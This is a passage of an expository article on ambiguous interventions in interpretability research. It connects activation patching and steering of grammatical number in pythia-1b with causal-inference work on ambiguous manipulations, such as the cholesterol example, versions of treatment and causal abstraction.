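# Ambiguous interventions on coarse-grained variables in language models

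## Changing a high-level variable inside a language model

Interpretability research studies how trained AI models compute their outputs. In much of this research, a researcher changes some of the numbers inside a running language model and records what happens to the output text. The description of the change is usually much less specific than the change itself. For example, "we set the subject to plural" may stand for new values in 256 separate numbers. Many other values would fit the same description, and they might have different effects. Philosophers and statisticians who study causation call this kind of change an ambiguous manipulation.

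The ambiguity matters because researchers use these experiments to support claims about what a model represents. They may conclude that a model stores the subject's grammatical number in a certain place and uses it to choose the verb form. But many different changes inside the model can count as switching the number between singular and plural. If the result depends on which one the researcher made, a claim that mentions only "singular" and "plural" leaves out part of what determined it.

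Subject-verb agreement is a convenient, simple example. English requires "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular in both, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the second one wrong.

### The parts of a model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and update these vectors in a stack of layers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies agreement in pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

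The residual stream is the vector that runs through the layers at one token position, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads (eight per layer in pythia-1b) combine information from the current position and earlier ones, so they can move the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other component of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at a single position. As Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) point out in *CausalGym*, the residual stream is a bottleneck because information about the input can affect the output only if it is present in the stream at some position in every layer.

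An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. It may be the residual stream or the output of one component, such as an attention head. A site is the place where a researcher changes an activation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix. This gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then exponentiates the logits and rescales them so that they sum to one. Since the rescaling is the same for every token, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

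$$\ell(\text{is}) - \ell(\text{are}) = \log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}$$

When the logit difference is zero, the two verbs are equally likely. On prompts like these where "is" is correct, pythia-1b's average difference is +3.48, and at that value "is" is about 32 times as likely as "are". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference as a measure because it controls for irrelevant effects. For example, a change that raises both verbs' logits equally does not affect the difference.

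### One patch, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with a value taken or computed from other runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure. Applied to agreement, with the site that Yao and colleagues identified, it goes like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. The target prompt is "The key to the cabinet" and the donor prompt is "The keys to the cabinet".
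2. Choose a site. Here it is the output of one attention head, head 7 in layer 13, at the final token, "cabinet". This output has 256 numbers.
3. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the head's output.
4. Run the model on the target prompt. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output with the saved one. Everything later in the model then computes as usual, but from an altered residual stream.
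5. Compare the logit difference with its value in the unpatched target run.

Averaged over 192 test pairs, the patch moved the logit difference from +3.48 to −1.25, so the typical patched run favours "are" by odds of about 3.5 to 1. Swapping the subject word in the prompt itself would have moved the difference to −3.48. The head accounts for 4.73 of the 6.96 units between the two prompts, or 68%, a share that Yao and colleagues call the head's sufficiency. Some of the rest passes through other parts of the model, including a weaker head in layer 15.

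The intervention could have targeted a different site. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2B on a similar task. In early layers, the effective position was the subject noun. By the later layers, the number signal had reached the final token, mostly through a single attention head. The instruction "set the subject to plural" does not specify which of these places to change.

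Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that some authors use "activation patching" to also cover zeroing an activation or adding noise to it. The stricter name for copying in an activation's value from a run on another input is "interchange intervention".

### Subspaces, DAS and steering vectors

The output of a head can carry more than grammatical number, and a patch of the whole output brings all of it across. Subspace patching copies only part of the activation. In the simplest case the researcher picks a direction, a vector $a$ of length one, and replaces only the component along it:

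$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + (a \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - a \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,a$$

Everything perpendicular to $a$ keeps its value from the target run. Yao and colleagues found one direction in the head's output that did the work of the whole:

| What the researcher replaces | Average logit difference (target's verb minus donor's verb) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.48 |
| The head's whole output, 256 dimensions | −1.25 |
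| One direction within that output | −1.50 |
| The other 255 dimensions | +3.71 |
| The subject word in the prompt | −3.48 |

They found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a random direction or subspace, patches it, and measures how far the model's output is from what a high-level hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace to shrink that gap, while the model's weights stay fixed.

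A toy network from the same paper shows why one might search over directions instead of patching single neurons. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its two hidden units, $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, hold the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the target input is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1). If $h_1$ stood for the first input, copying it from the donor would change the answer to "true". But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". This works because the network represents the first input separately, along a direction that involves both units.

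To score such results, researchers use interchange intervention accuracy: the share of patches after which the model gives the output that the high-level hypothesis predicts. For $n$ pairs of target and donor prompts,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i^{\text{patched}} = y_i^{\text{predicted}}\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. On agreement, the hypothesis "the verb takes the number of the subject" predicts "are" whenever the donor's subject is plural. The score registers only which answer comes out on top, so a patch that ends at −1.25 and one that ends at −1.50 both count as full successes.

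DAS tends to be better than other methods at changing the output, as expected, since it is trained to do so. In pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues measured an average effect across 29 linguistic tasks of 10.74 for DAS and 3.66 for directions taken from a linear classifier, on a log-odds scale. After they adjusted for how well each method could force the model into arbitrary pairings of input and output, the classifier directions scored higher, 4.24 to 3.34. A large effect from a learned subspace is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

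Steering uses a vector $v$ prepared in advance instead of a donor run. The researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation, giving $h + \alpha v$, whatever the prompt. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took as $v$ the direction along which the key head's outputs varied most on English sentences, and chose the strength $\alpha$ on a validation set. Adding the vector turned singular Spanish verbs plural, and subtracting it turned plural ones singular. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) instead reflects the activation, reversing the sign of its component along a grammatical-number axis.

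A patched-in head output is one the model produced on some prompt, whereas a steered activation may be unlike anything in the natural distribution (the activations a model produces on ordinary inputs, without intervention). *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, therefore treats steering as weaker evidence about mechanism. Steering a component can control the output even if that component has the same value on every input, in which case the model cannot be using it to tell inputs apart.

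### Causal models and the do notation

The word "set" in "set the subject to plural" has an exact meaning in the theory of structural causal models. Each variable in such a model has a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. Two variables are enough to model subject-verb agreement, the number of the subject $N$ and the verb $V$. The prompt fixes $N$, and the mechanism for $V$ gives "is" if $N$ is singular and "are" if $N$ is plural.

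An intervention, written $do(N = \text{plural})$, replaces the mechanism of $N$ with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Recomputing the model then gives $V$ = "are". Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees "are" in a correct sentence can infer that the subject is plural, but forcing the verb with $do(V = \text{are})$ gives no information about the subject, which keeps whatever number the prompt gave it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe the intervention as severing a variable's dependence on its causes in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

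A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms are known formulas. A researcher can set any of these variables to an exact value. The patch above is the intervention $do(h = h_{\text{donor}})$, where $h$ is the head's output. It has one definite result for a given prompt because every number in $h_{\text{donor}}$ is fixed. But $N$ is not one of the network's variables, so $do(N = \text{plural})$ is ambiguous until a researcher decides which activations count as $N$ being plural.

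### Which activations count as plural

$N$ is a coarse-grained variable: a high-level quantity computed from many low-level ones, so that several low-level states give it the same value. The function that assigns each low-level state its high-level value is the abstraction map, written $\tau$. One common choice for $\tau$ is a classifier. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), for instance, small classifiers trained on hidden states decode whether the subject is singular or plural. A linear one has the form

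$$\tau(h) = \text{plural if } a \cdot h > c, \text{ otherwise singular}$$

for some direction $a$ and threshold $c$. This map splits the space of activations into two halves, and every vector in one half counts as plural. With 256 dimensions there are 255 independent directions in which one can move an activation, as far as one likes, without changing $a \cdot h$ at all.

A stricter map would count an activation as plural if the model produces it on a prompt with a plural subject, and would assign no value to an activation that no prompt produces. This rules out most of the half-space, but it still leaves a different vector for "The keys to the cabinet", "The authors near the senators" and any other plural prompt whose activation at the site is not an exact duplicate.

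Each low-level change that sets $N$ to plural is a realisation of $do(N = \text{plural})$. Examples include copying the head's whole output from a plural donor, copying only a single direction of that output, and adding a steering vector at any strength that moves the activation past the threshold.

Lumping many states together under one value is often harmless. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trained bird pecks at anything red. Crimson and scarlet are different low-level states, but the bird pecks at both, so calling them both "red" loses no information relevant to the pecking. For any given $\tau$, one has to check that it merges only states that have the same effect.

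Number in pythia-1b has done fairly well on this check so far. Suppose that $\tau$ classifies the head's output by its component along the direction DAS found. Replacing the other 255 dimensions with the donor's barely changed the preference between verb forms, from +3.48 to +3.71. But that experiment tried only the shifts that separate a prompt from its partner, a tiny sample of what the map allows. Even the two successful patches, at −1.25 and −1.50, differ in the size of their effect, though both favor the same verb.

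*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a short list of active features, to the smaller model pythia-70m. Removing certain plural features from a plural subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, but plural nouns also carried features that had no effect on the verb when altered. Suppose a different map $\tau$ is a classifier that relies on both kinds of feature. One realisation of "plural" could switch on the features that affect the verb, while another could push the classifier past its threshold using only the features that don't. Both activations would count as plural, but the first would be expected to give "are" and the second to leave "is" in place. If the outputs did differ in this way, setting the subject to plural would have no single effect.

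## Ambiguous manipulations and the cholesterol example

Two activations can both count as "plural" and still lead a model to produce different verbs. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the general problem with an example from medicine. They argue that how someone sets a variable often matters, because many variables are functions of other variables. Theories of causation at the time assumed that it made no difference, as long as exactly one variable was set. They call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect.

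The variable in the example is total cholesterol, which combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Researchers who don't know this notice that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend low-cholesterol diets. But different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with them have very different results.

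### Two routes to the same cholesterol level

In the numerical version, HDL and LDL can each be High or Low. Total cholesterol is Low if both are Low, High if both are High, and Medium if only one is High. HDL is High in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. HDL affects the risk of Disease 1, and LDL affects the risk of Disease 2. All the probabilities are invented for the example.

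| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Probability of heart disease | Probability of Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose a doctor wants to set a patient's total cholesterol to Medium, and two drugs can do it. One makes HDL Low and LDL High, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease. The other makes HDL High and LDL Low, which gives a probability of 0.1. Both drugs carry out $do(\text{TC} = \text{Medium})$ exactly as specified.

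A researcher who gives no drugs and only observes people with Medium cholesterol finds a third number, because this group is a mixture of the two combinations:

$$P(\text{HD} \mid \text{TC} = \text{Medium}) = \frac{0.32 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.1}{0.32 + 0.12} = \frac{0.268}{0.44} \approx 0.61$$

The rate in the whole population is 0.192 + 0.268 + 0.024 = 0.484, so the observer finds that Medium cholesterol goes with somewhat more heart disease than average. An experiment with the first drug shows a much larger increase, and one with the second shows a large decrease. Nobody has made an error, and larger samples would not make the three numbers agree.

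### What to answer when there is no single effect

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe how setting total cholesterol to Medium affects heart disease. The most informative is to give the full range of possibilities, which here is that the probability of heart disease becomes either 0.8 or 0.1. A less informative one is to say "can't tell".

A Bayesian would put a prior on the underlying variables and average over them. If the first route has probability $w$, the average is $0.1 + 0.7w$. With $w = 0.5$ this is 0.45, slightly below the population rate. With $w = 0.73$, the share of that combination among people who already have Medium cholesterol, it is 0.61. Whether Medium cholesterol looks protective or harmful therefore depends on the prior, with the switch at about $w = 0.55$.

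The last option is to report one of the possible numbers, such as 0.1, as though it were the only one. Spirtes and Scheines call this misleading, and point out that a randomised clinical trial would produce this kind of answer. A trial assigns patients to treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups are alike at the start and a later difference between them must come from the treatment. But if all the treated patients take the same drug, they all reach Medium by the same route. A large trial of the second drug would put the probability of heart disease very close to 0.1. Its records would show total cholesterol at Medium for each treated patient, with no sign that another drug could have led to 0.8.

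If another team then ran a trial with the first drug, the result would look like a failed replication. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden ambiguity may explain why some real experiments in psychology and medicine don't replicate, and why some experiments disagree with observational studies. An activation-patching experiment that always sets a variable in the same way has the same weakness. Running it on more prompts makes the estimate for that realisation more precise but gives no information about the others.

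### An effect that is the same by either route

The second example changes only the probabilities of heart disease. They are now 0.1 when total cholesterol is Low, 0.3 when it is Medium and 0.8 when it is High, whatever the combination of HDL and LDL. The doctor's choice of drug no longer matters for the heart:

| Group | Heart disease, first example | Heart disease, second example | Disease 1, both examples |
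|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| People observed at Medium | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Set to Medium with HDL Low, LDL High | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Set to Medium with HDL High, LDL Low | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Spirtes and Scheines call an effect determinate when every way of carrying out the manipulation produces the same effect. In the second example, setting total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on Disease 1 is still indeterminate because Disease 1 depends on HDL alone. Whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable therefore depends on the outcome being studied.

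The same holds for grammatical number in a language model. Judging only by the two successful patches in pythia-1b, changing the number has a determinate effect on which verb is preferred but not on the strength of the preference.

### Why determinate effects violate faithfulness

Researchers who can't experiment often use algorithms that test which variables in the data are independent of each other and infer a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. These algorithms usually assume the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything that isn't one of its effects, once the values of its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. It excludes, for example, a cause that acts along two paths that cancel exactly, so that cause and effect look unrelated.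 The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires very special parameter values, which have probability zero under any ordinary prior.

A determinate effect requires such special values. If total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease, then HDL and LDL provide no further information about heart disease once total cholesterol is known. The causal graph doesn't imply this independence, since it has arrows from both HDL and LDL to heart disease. The independence holds only because two of the probabilities, one for each combination of HDL and LDL that gives Medium total cholesterol, happen to be equal. Faithfulness therefore implies that the effect is not determinate. Spirtes and Scheines respond by weakening the assumption to allow this kind of equality.

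One can also take the clash as a reason not to expect determinate effects by default. If the two probabilities were unrelated, they would almost never be exactly equal, so a determinate effect needs an explanation. In Yablo's example, the explanation is that training made the bird respond to redness in any shade. Training could likewise make a language model respond to grammatical number as such, but a researcher would have to test for that rather than assume it.

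### What observational data can reveal

Spirtes and Scheines also ask how much one could learn from unlimited observational data alone on total cholesterol, heart disease and the two other illnesses, without measurements of HDL or LDL. These four variables give 12 questions of the form "does setting this variable change that one?". An algorithm that assumes all manipulations are unambiguous answers six of them in the first example and eight in the second. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity answers only two in the first and six in the second. One of the six still answered in the second example is the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, which the algorithm correctly equates with the observed rate of heart disease at each cholesterol level.

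The second example allows more answers because its data contain an extra independence. Among people with Medium cholesterol in the first example, heart disease affects 36% of those with Disease 1 and 77% of those without it, since Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL. In the second example, the rate is 30% in both groups. An observer who had measured only total cholesterol and heart disease could not make this comparison.

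Some of the answers the algorithm loses were wrong anyway. When it assumes unambiguous manipulations, it concludes that setting total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. In fact, setting it to Medium changes the probability of the disease from 0.34 to either 0.2 or 0.9. Casini, Moneta and Capasso explain the mistake in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent in the whole population but dependent among people with the same total cholesterol. At Medium, exactly one of HDL and LDL is High, so a person without Disease 1 probably has high LDL and is at greater risk of Disease 2 (78%, against 49% for a person with Disease 1). Standard algorithms interpret this pattern as two separate causes with a common effect, so they reverse both arrows and conclude that the diseases cause the cholesterol level.

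For Casini and colleagues, a variable like total cholesterol is ill-defined only relative to a set of variables. In their version of the example, eating dairy products raises LDL. Total cholesterol is well-defined in a study of dairy and cholesterol, where it is only an effect, but becomes ill-defined once the study includes heart disease or Disease 1. They propose expressing each measured variable as a combination of independent random influences, which statistical methods can recover if the influences are not normally distributed. In the study of the two diseases, total cholesterol has no random influence of its own. It shares all its variation with one disease or the other, which shows that it is a composite. Spirtes and Scheines had a less complete solution. In the harder cases they examined, the data at least showed that the algorithm was unreliable, but they had no general condition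 for when this would happen.

### Confounding, noise, differences between subjects and side effects

Confounding is the best-known reason why observation and experiment disagree. If people who exercise have lower LDL and also healthier hearts for other reasons, the observed link between LDL and heart disease will exaggerate the effect of LDL. Randomisation solves this by breaking the connection between exercise and treatment, which leaves a single correct answer. But in the cholesterol example, two perfectly randomised trials can still give 0.8 and 0.1.

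Ambiguity also differs from random noise. If the probability of heart disease is 0.8, one patient in five escapes it, so small trials of the same drug will differ by chance, while larger trials will agree. Language models have essentially none of this noise, since the same prompt and the same patch give the same logits every time, but two realisations of "plural" can still give different logits.

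Effects can also vary between subjects. A drug might help young patients and harm old ones, though each patient would still have one response to it. A treatment is ambiguous when even a single patient has more than one potential outcome under the same label. *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment* describes how this can happen when a treatment has several unrecognised versions. Ambiguity and variation between subjects are easy to separate in language models. If a researcher keeps the prompt fixed, changes only the realisation, and gets a different output, the cause is ambiguity. If one fixed realisation works on some prompts and fails on others, the effect varies between prompts.

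It is harder to distinguish ambiguity from side effects. Suppose a drug brings total cholesterol to Medium and also raises blood pressure. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* defines a manipulation of a variable as an action that sets it and leaves the other variables in the model alone, so whether the drug manipulates cholesterol in this sense depends on which other variables the model includes. If the model contains only total cholesterol and heart disease, the drug is a clean manipulation of cholesterol, and its effect on blood pressure is one more hidden difference between realisations. If the model also contains blood pressure, the drug is an intervention on two variables. Similarly, when a researcher patches a head's whole output, whether the extra information in the patch counts as a side effect depends on whether the researcher's hypothesis has a variable for it.

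### Versions of treatment in epidemiology

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, discuss the same problem under the name "multiple versions of treatment". Their methods usually assume what they call consistency:

$$Y_i = Y_i(t) \quad \text{if } T_i = t$$

Here $T_i$ is the treatment that person $i$ received, $Y_i$ is the observed outcome, and $Y_i(t)$ is the outcome that person would have under treatment $t$. The notation $Y_i(t)$ makes sense only if the outcome depends on $t$ and not on how the person came to receive it. Otherwise, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns, a study ends up comparing different treatments under the same label. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that consistency still allows different versions of a treatment, as long as the differences don't meaningfully change the effect on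 the outcome. This condition is close to what Spirtes and Scheines mean by a determinate effect.

Real treatments are often ambiguous. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out that "starting breastfeeding" can mean a few weeks or many months, with or without other food. Sometimes only one value of the variable is ambiguous. Receiving a liver transplant has many versions because donor livers vary in quality, while *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* treats going without one as having a single version. Similarly, in the cholesterol example, Medium has two realisations, while Low and High have one each.

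The EXACT trial, which compared rehabilitation with advice alone, is closer to an interpretability experiment. Its researchers wanted to know how much of rehabilitation's effect on patients' lower-limb function came through physical activity, which they classified as "low" or "high". Estimating this requires every way of setting a patient's activity to a given level to have the same effect on limb function. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* calls this assumption "at best only approximately satisfied". A classifier that divides a language model's activations into "singular" and "plural" requires a similar assumption about all activations on the same side of its threshold.

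The longest-running argument has been about obesity. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that it is too vague to ask what would happen if a person had a body mass index (BMI) of 20, because diet, exercise and liposuction could all produce that BMI but affect mortality differently. They wanted researchers to ask about specific interventions instead. Many studies still estimate the effect of BMI itself. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases*, which does so for Belgium, acknowledges that its estimates assume all interventions on BMI have the same effect on chronic disease, and that this is unlikely to be true.

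Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that the demand for specific interventions is a double standard. "One hour of strenuous exercise a day" is ambiguous too, since running and boxing may affect mortality differently. Running can mean sprinting or middle-distance running, sprinting can mean 100 metres or 200, and so on. If a causal question is well-defined only once every such detail is settled, nobody can ever ask a well-defined one. They also point out that the method sometimes hardly matters. Several types of drug lower blood pressure by different mechanisms, and patients generally benefit whichever one they take.

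The blood pressure example seems to me more a case of an approximately determinate effect than an objection. Doctors could recognise it as one only because they had tried several kinds of drug.

 

The regress is a real difficulty for epidemiology, but a researcher can stop specifying once the remaining differences no longer affect the outcome. Only further evidence can show that this point has been reached. In a neural network, the regress also ends for a simpler reason, which is that nothing remains to specify once a researcher has fixed the prompt, the site and every number in the activation.

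Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, uses those models in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) to reject the premise of the obesity argument. He argues that practical interventions have side effects that researchers must account for, but that the effect of obesity itself is defined independently of them. This reply works if obesity has its own effect on mortality. It would not help with total cholesterol in the first example, where heart disease responds only to HDL and LDL and the total has no further effect.

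### Averages and the direction of causation

So far the direction of causation has been clear, and only the size or sign of the effect has depended on the realisation. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give an example in which the direction depends on it too. There are four low-level variables. $X_1$ causes $Y_1$, with $Y_1 = X_1$, and $Y_2$ causes $X_2$, with $X_2 = Y_2$. The high-level variables are the averages:

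$$\bar{X} = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}, \qquad \bar{Y} = \frac{Y_1 + Y_2}{2}$$

To raise $\bar{X}$ by $\Delta$, one can add $\Delta + c$ to $X_1$ and $\Delta - c$ to $X_2$, for any number $c$. Only $X_1$ affects $\bar{Y}$, so $\bar{Y}$ changes by $(\Delta + c)/2$. Since $c$ can be any number, this change can be any amount, including zero.

Suppose one person can change only $X_1$ and $Y_1$. This person finds that raising $\bar{X}$ raises $\bar{Y}$, while raising $\bar{Y}$ leaves $\bar{X}$ alone, and concludes that $\bar{X}$ causes $\bar{Y}$. A second person, who can change only $X_2$ and $Y_2$, finds the reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even the causal direction between such variables depends on the available actions as well as on the system. They therefore propose defining causal direction relative to a list of elementary actions. On their definition, $X$ causes $Y$ if each action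 on the list either changes $X$ and preserves the relation between the two, or leaves $X$ alone and changes the relation.

In a transformer, the causal direction between individual activations is always known, because later layers compute their values from earlier ones. But a high-level variable that averages over early and late layers could behave like $\bar{X}$.

### Specifying the realisation

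Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, accept that most aggregate variables are ambiguous. They define an intervention on a high-level variable as setting its value and specifying a probability distribution over the low-level states that have that value. This makes the effect definite, though a different distribution may give a different effect.

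They illustrate this with two identical shops that sell the same two products. Suppose the prices are 10 and 2, and that sales of the two products are independent and vary equally. Each owner wants to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. In past data, revenue rises by 6 on average for each additional item. The first owner sets the total while keeping the mix of products that normally goes with it, and also finds an average increase of 6 per item. The second uses advertising to change only the sales of the cheap product, and finds an increase of 2 per item.

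The first owner's experiment matches the past data, so this owner concludes that the relation between sales and revenue is unconfounded. The second owner's experiment doesn't match, which usually indicates confounding. Yet the shops are identical, and nothing confounds the underlying relation between each product's sales and its revenue. Zhu and colleagues conclude that confounding between aggregate variables depends on the realisation. They also show that a suitable realisation can sometimes make an aggregate relation look unconfounded when the low-level relation is confounded.

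The first paper uses what it calls the natural realisation, which draws the low-level states from the distribution they have when nobody intervenes. It proves that if the low-level relation is unconfounded, an experiment of this kind always agrees with observation. In the cholesterol example, 73% of patients would reach Medium through high LDL and 27% through high HDL, and the rate of heart disease would be 0.61. VanderWeele and Hernán likewise consider effects defined by drawing the version of a treatment from a distribution chosen in advance.

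A risk calculated this way depends on the population. If HDL were High in half of all people instead of a fifth, the natural realisation of Medium would give a risk of 0.38 rather than 0.61, even though cholesterol would affect the heart in the same way. The 0.61 is also an average over ways of reaching Medium that have conflicting effects, and no patient in the example has that risk.

Activation patching comes close to a natural realisation when the researcher draws donor prompts at random from ordinary text with plural subjects. The measured effect then depends on which texts the researcher samples, and averaging over donors can hide the fact that some push the verb in opposite directions. A steering vector is a different realisation of "plural", so its effect may differ from that of patching.

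## When a coarse-grained variable has a well-defined effect

An effect is determinate if every realisation produces it. The theory of causal abstraction extends this idea from single effects to whole models. It compares a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, with a simpler one whose variables are coarse-grained, and gives conditions under which the simpler model accurately describes the detailed one. But a researcher can meet these conditions easily by leaving out the realisations that conflict or by choosing $\tau$ to fit the results.

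### The consistency condition

Call the detailed model $L$ and the simple model $H$. The abstraction map $\tau$ turns each state of $L$ into a state of $H$. A second function, $\omega$, does the same for interventions: for each allowed low-level intervention $i$, it gives the high-level intervention that $i$ carries out. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the two models are consistent if

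$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every allowed } i$$

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result, while on the right we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. In the agreement example, $i$ overwrites the attention head's output with a vector that counts as plural, and $\omega(i)$ is $do(N = \text{plural})$. The simple model then gives "are", so the condition holds for this $i$ if the patched network also prefers "are". The condition has to hold for every prompt and every allowed vector.

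Suppose that $i$ and $j$ are two realisations of the same high-level intervention, so that $\omega(i) = \omega(j)$. Then

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(j)}) = \tau(\text{Run}(L_j))$$

Consistency therefore means that allowed realisations can't conflict on outcomes that $H$ contains, though they can differ in ways that $\tau$ discards. So the two successful patches in pythia-1b agree if $\tau$ records only the preferred verb, but conflict if it records the logit difference.

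### An average that passes and one that fails

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, prove that averages can pass this test under a simple condition. Take two causes, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and two effects, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The high-level model contains only the averages $\bar W$ and $\bar Z$. In the first system,

$$Z_1 = W_1, \qquad Z_2 = 2W_1 + 3W_2$$

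One more unit of $W_1$ adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the total of the effects, and one more unit of $W_2$ also adds 3. It makes no difference which cause a researcher raises, so $\bar Z = 3 \bar W$. The second system changes one coefficient, to $Z_2 = 2W_1 + W_2$. A unit of $W_2$ now adds only 1. Here are three ways to set $\bar W$ to 2:

| $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $\bar Z$ in the first system | $\bar Z$ in the second system |
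|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The first system passes and the second fails. In general, with $n$ causes and $m$ effects, the averages pass if every cause contributes the same total $a$ to the effects, in which case $\bar Z = (an/m)\bar W$ plus noise. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as $a/m$, but the algebra gives $an/m$, as does *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018).) As with total cholesterol, the result depends on the outcome being considered. If the high-level model also included $Z_1$ as a separate variable, the first system would fail too, because $Z_1$ would be 4, 2 or 0 depending on the realisation.

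### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues work with probabilistic models, so their version of the condition requires the two sides to have the same probability distribution. When it holds, they call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one. They also require every high-level intervention to have at least one realisation under $\omega$, so that claims about setting a high-level variable refer to something one could do. Finally, $\omega$ must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention only adds to another, the same must be true of their translations.

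The second requirement excludes some odd cases. Suppose that $X_1$ is always 1, $X_2$ varies, and the high-level variable $Y$ is their sum. One might translate "set $X_2$ to 0" as $do(Y = 1)$ and "set both to 0" as $do(Y = 0)$. Both translations predict the right distributions. But a researcher who has set $X_2$ to 0 can get the second low-level intervention by also setting $X_1$ to 0, whereas at the high level they must undo $do(Y = 1)$ to apply $do(Y = 0)$.

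On this account, ambiguous manipulations arise when a high-level model is not an exact transformation of the underlying one. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol. They take the strict view that a statement like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if the transformation is exact.

Exactness depends on which interventions one allows. In Rubenstein and colleagues' result on averages, a researcher may set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. Setting $W_1$ alone is not allowed. It would shift $\bar W$ without fixing its value, so it would have no high-level counterpart. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that none of their examples would remain exact if they allowed larger sets of interventions.

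### τ-abstraction and strong τ-abstraction

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other because each has only one possible set of background conditions and the only allowed "intervention" is to do nothing. In another example, $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in one model, but the two variables are causally unrelated in the other. If the only interventions allowed are setting $X_1$ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, one can choose $\omega$ so that the models count as equivalent.

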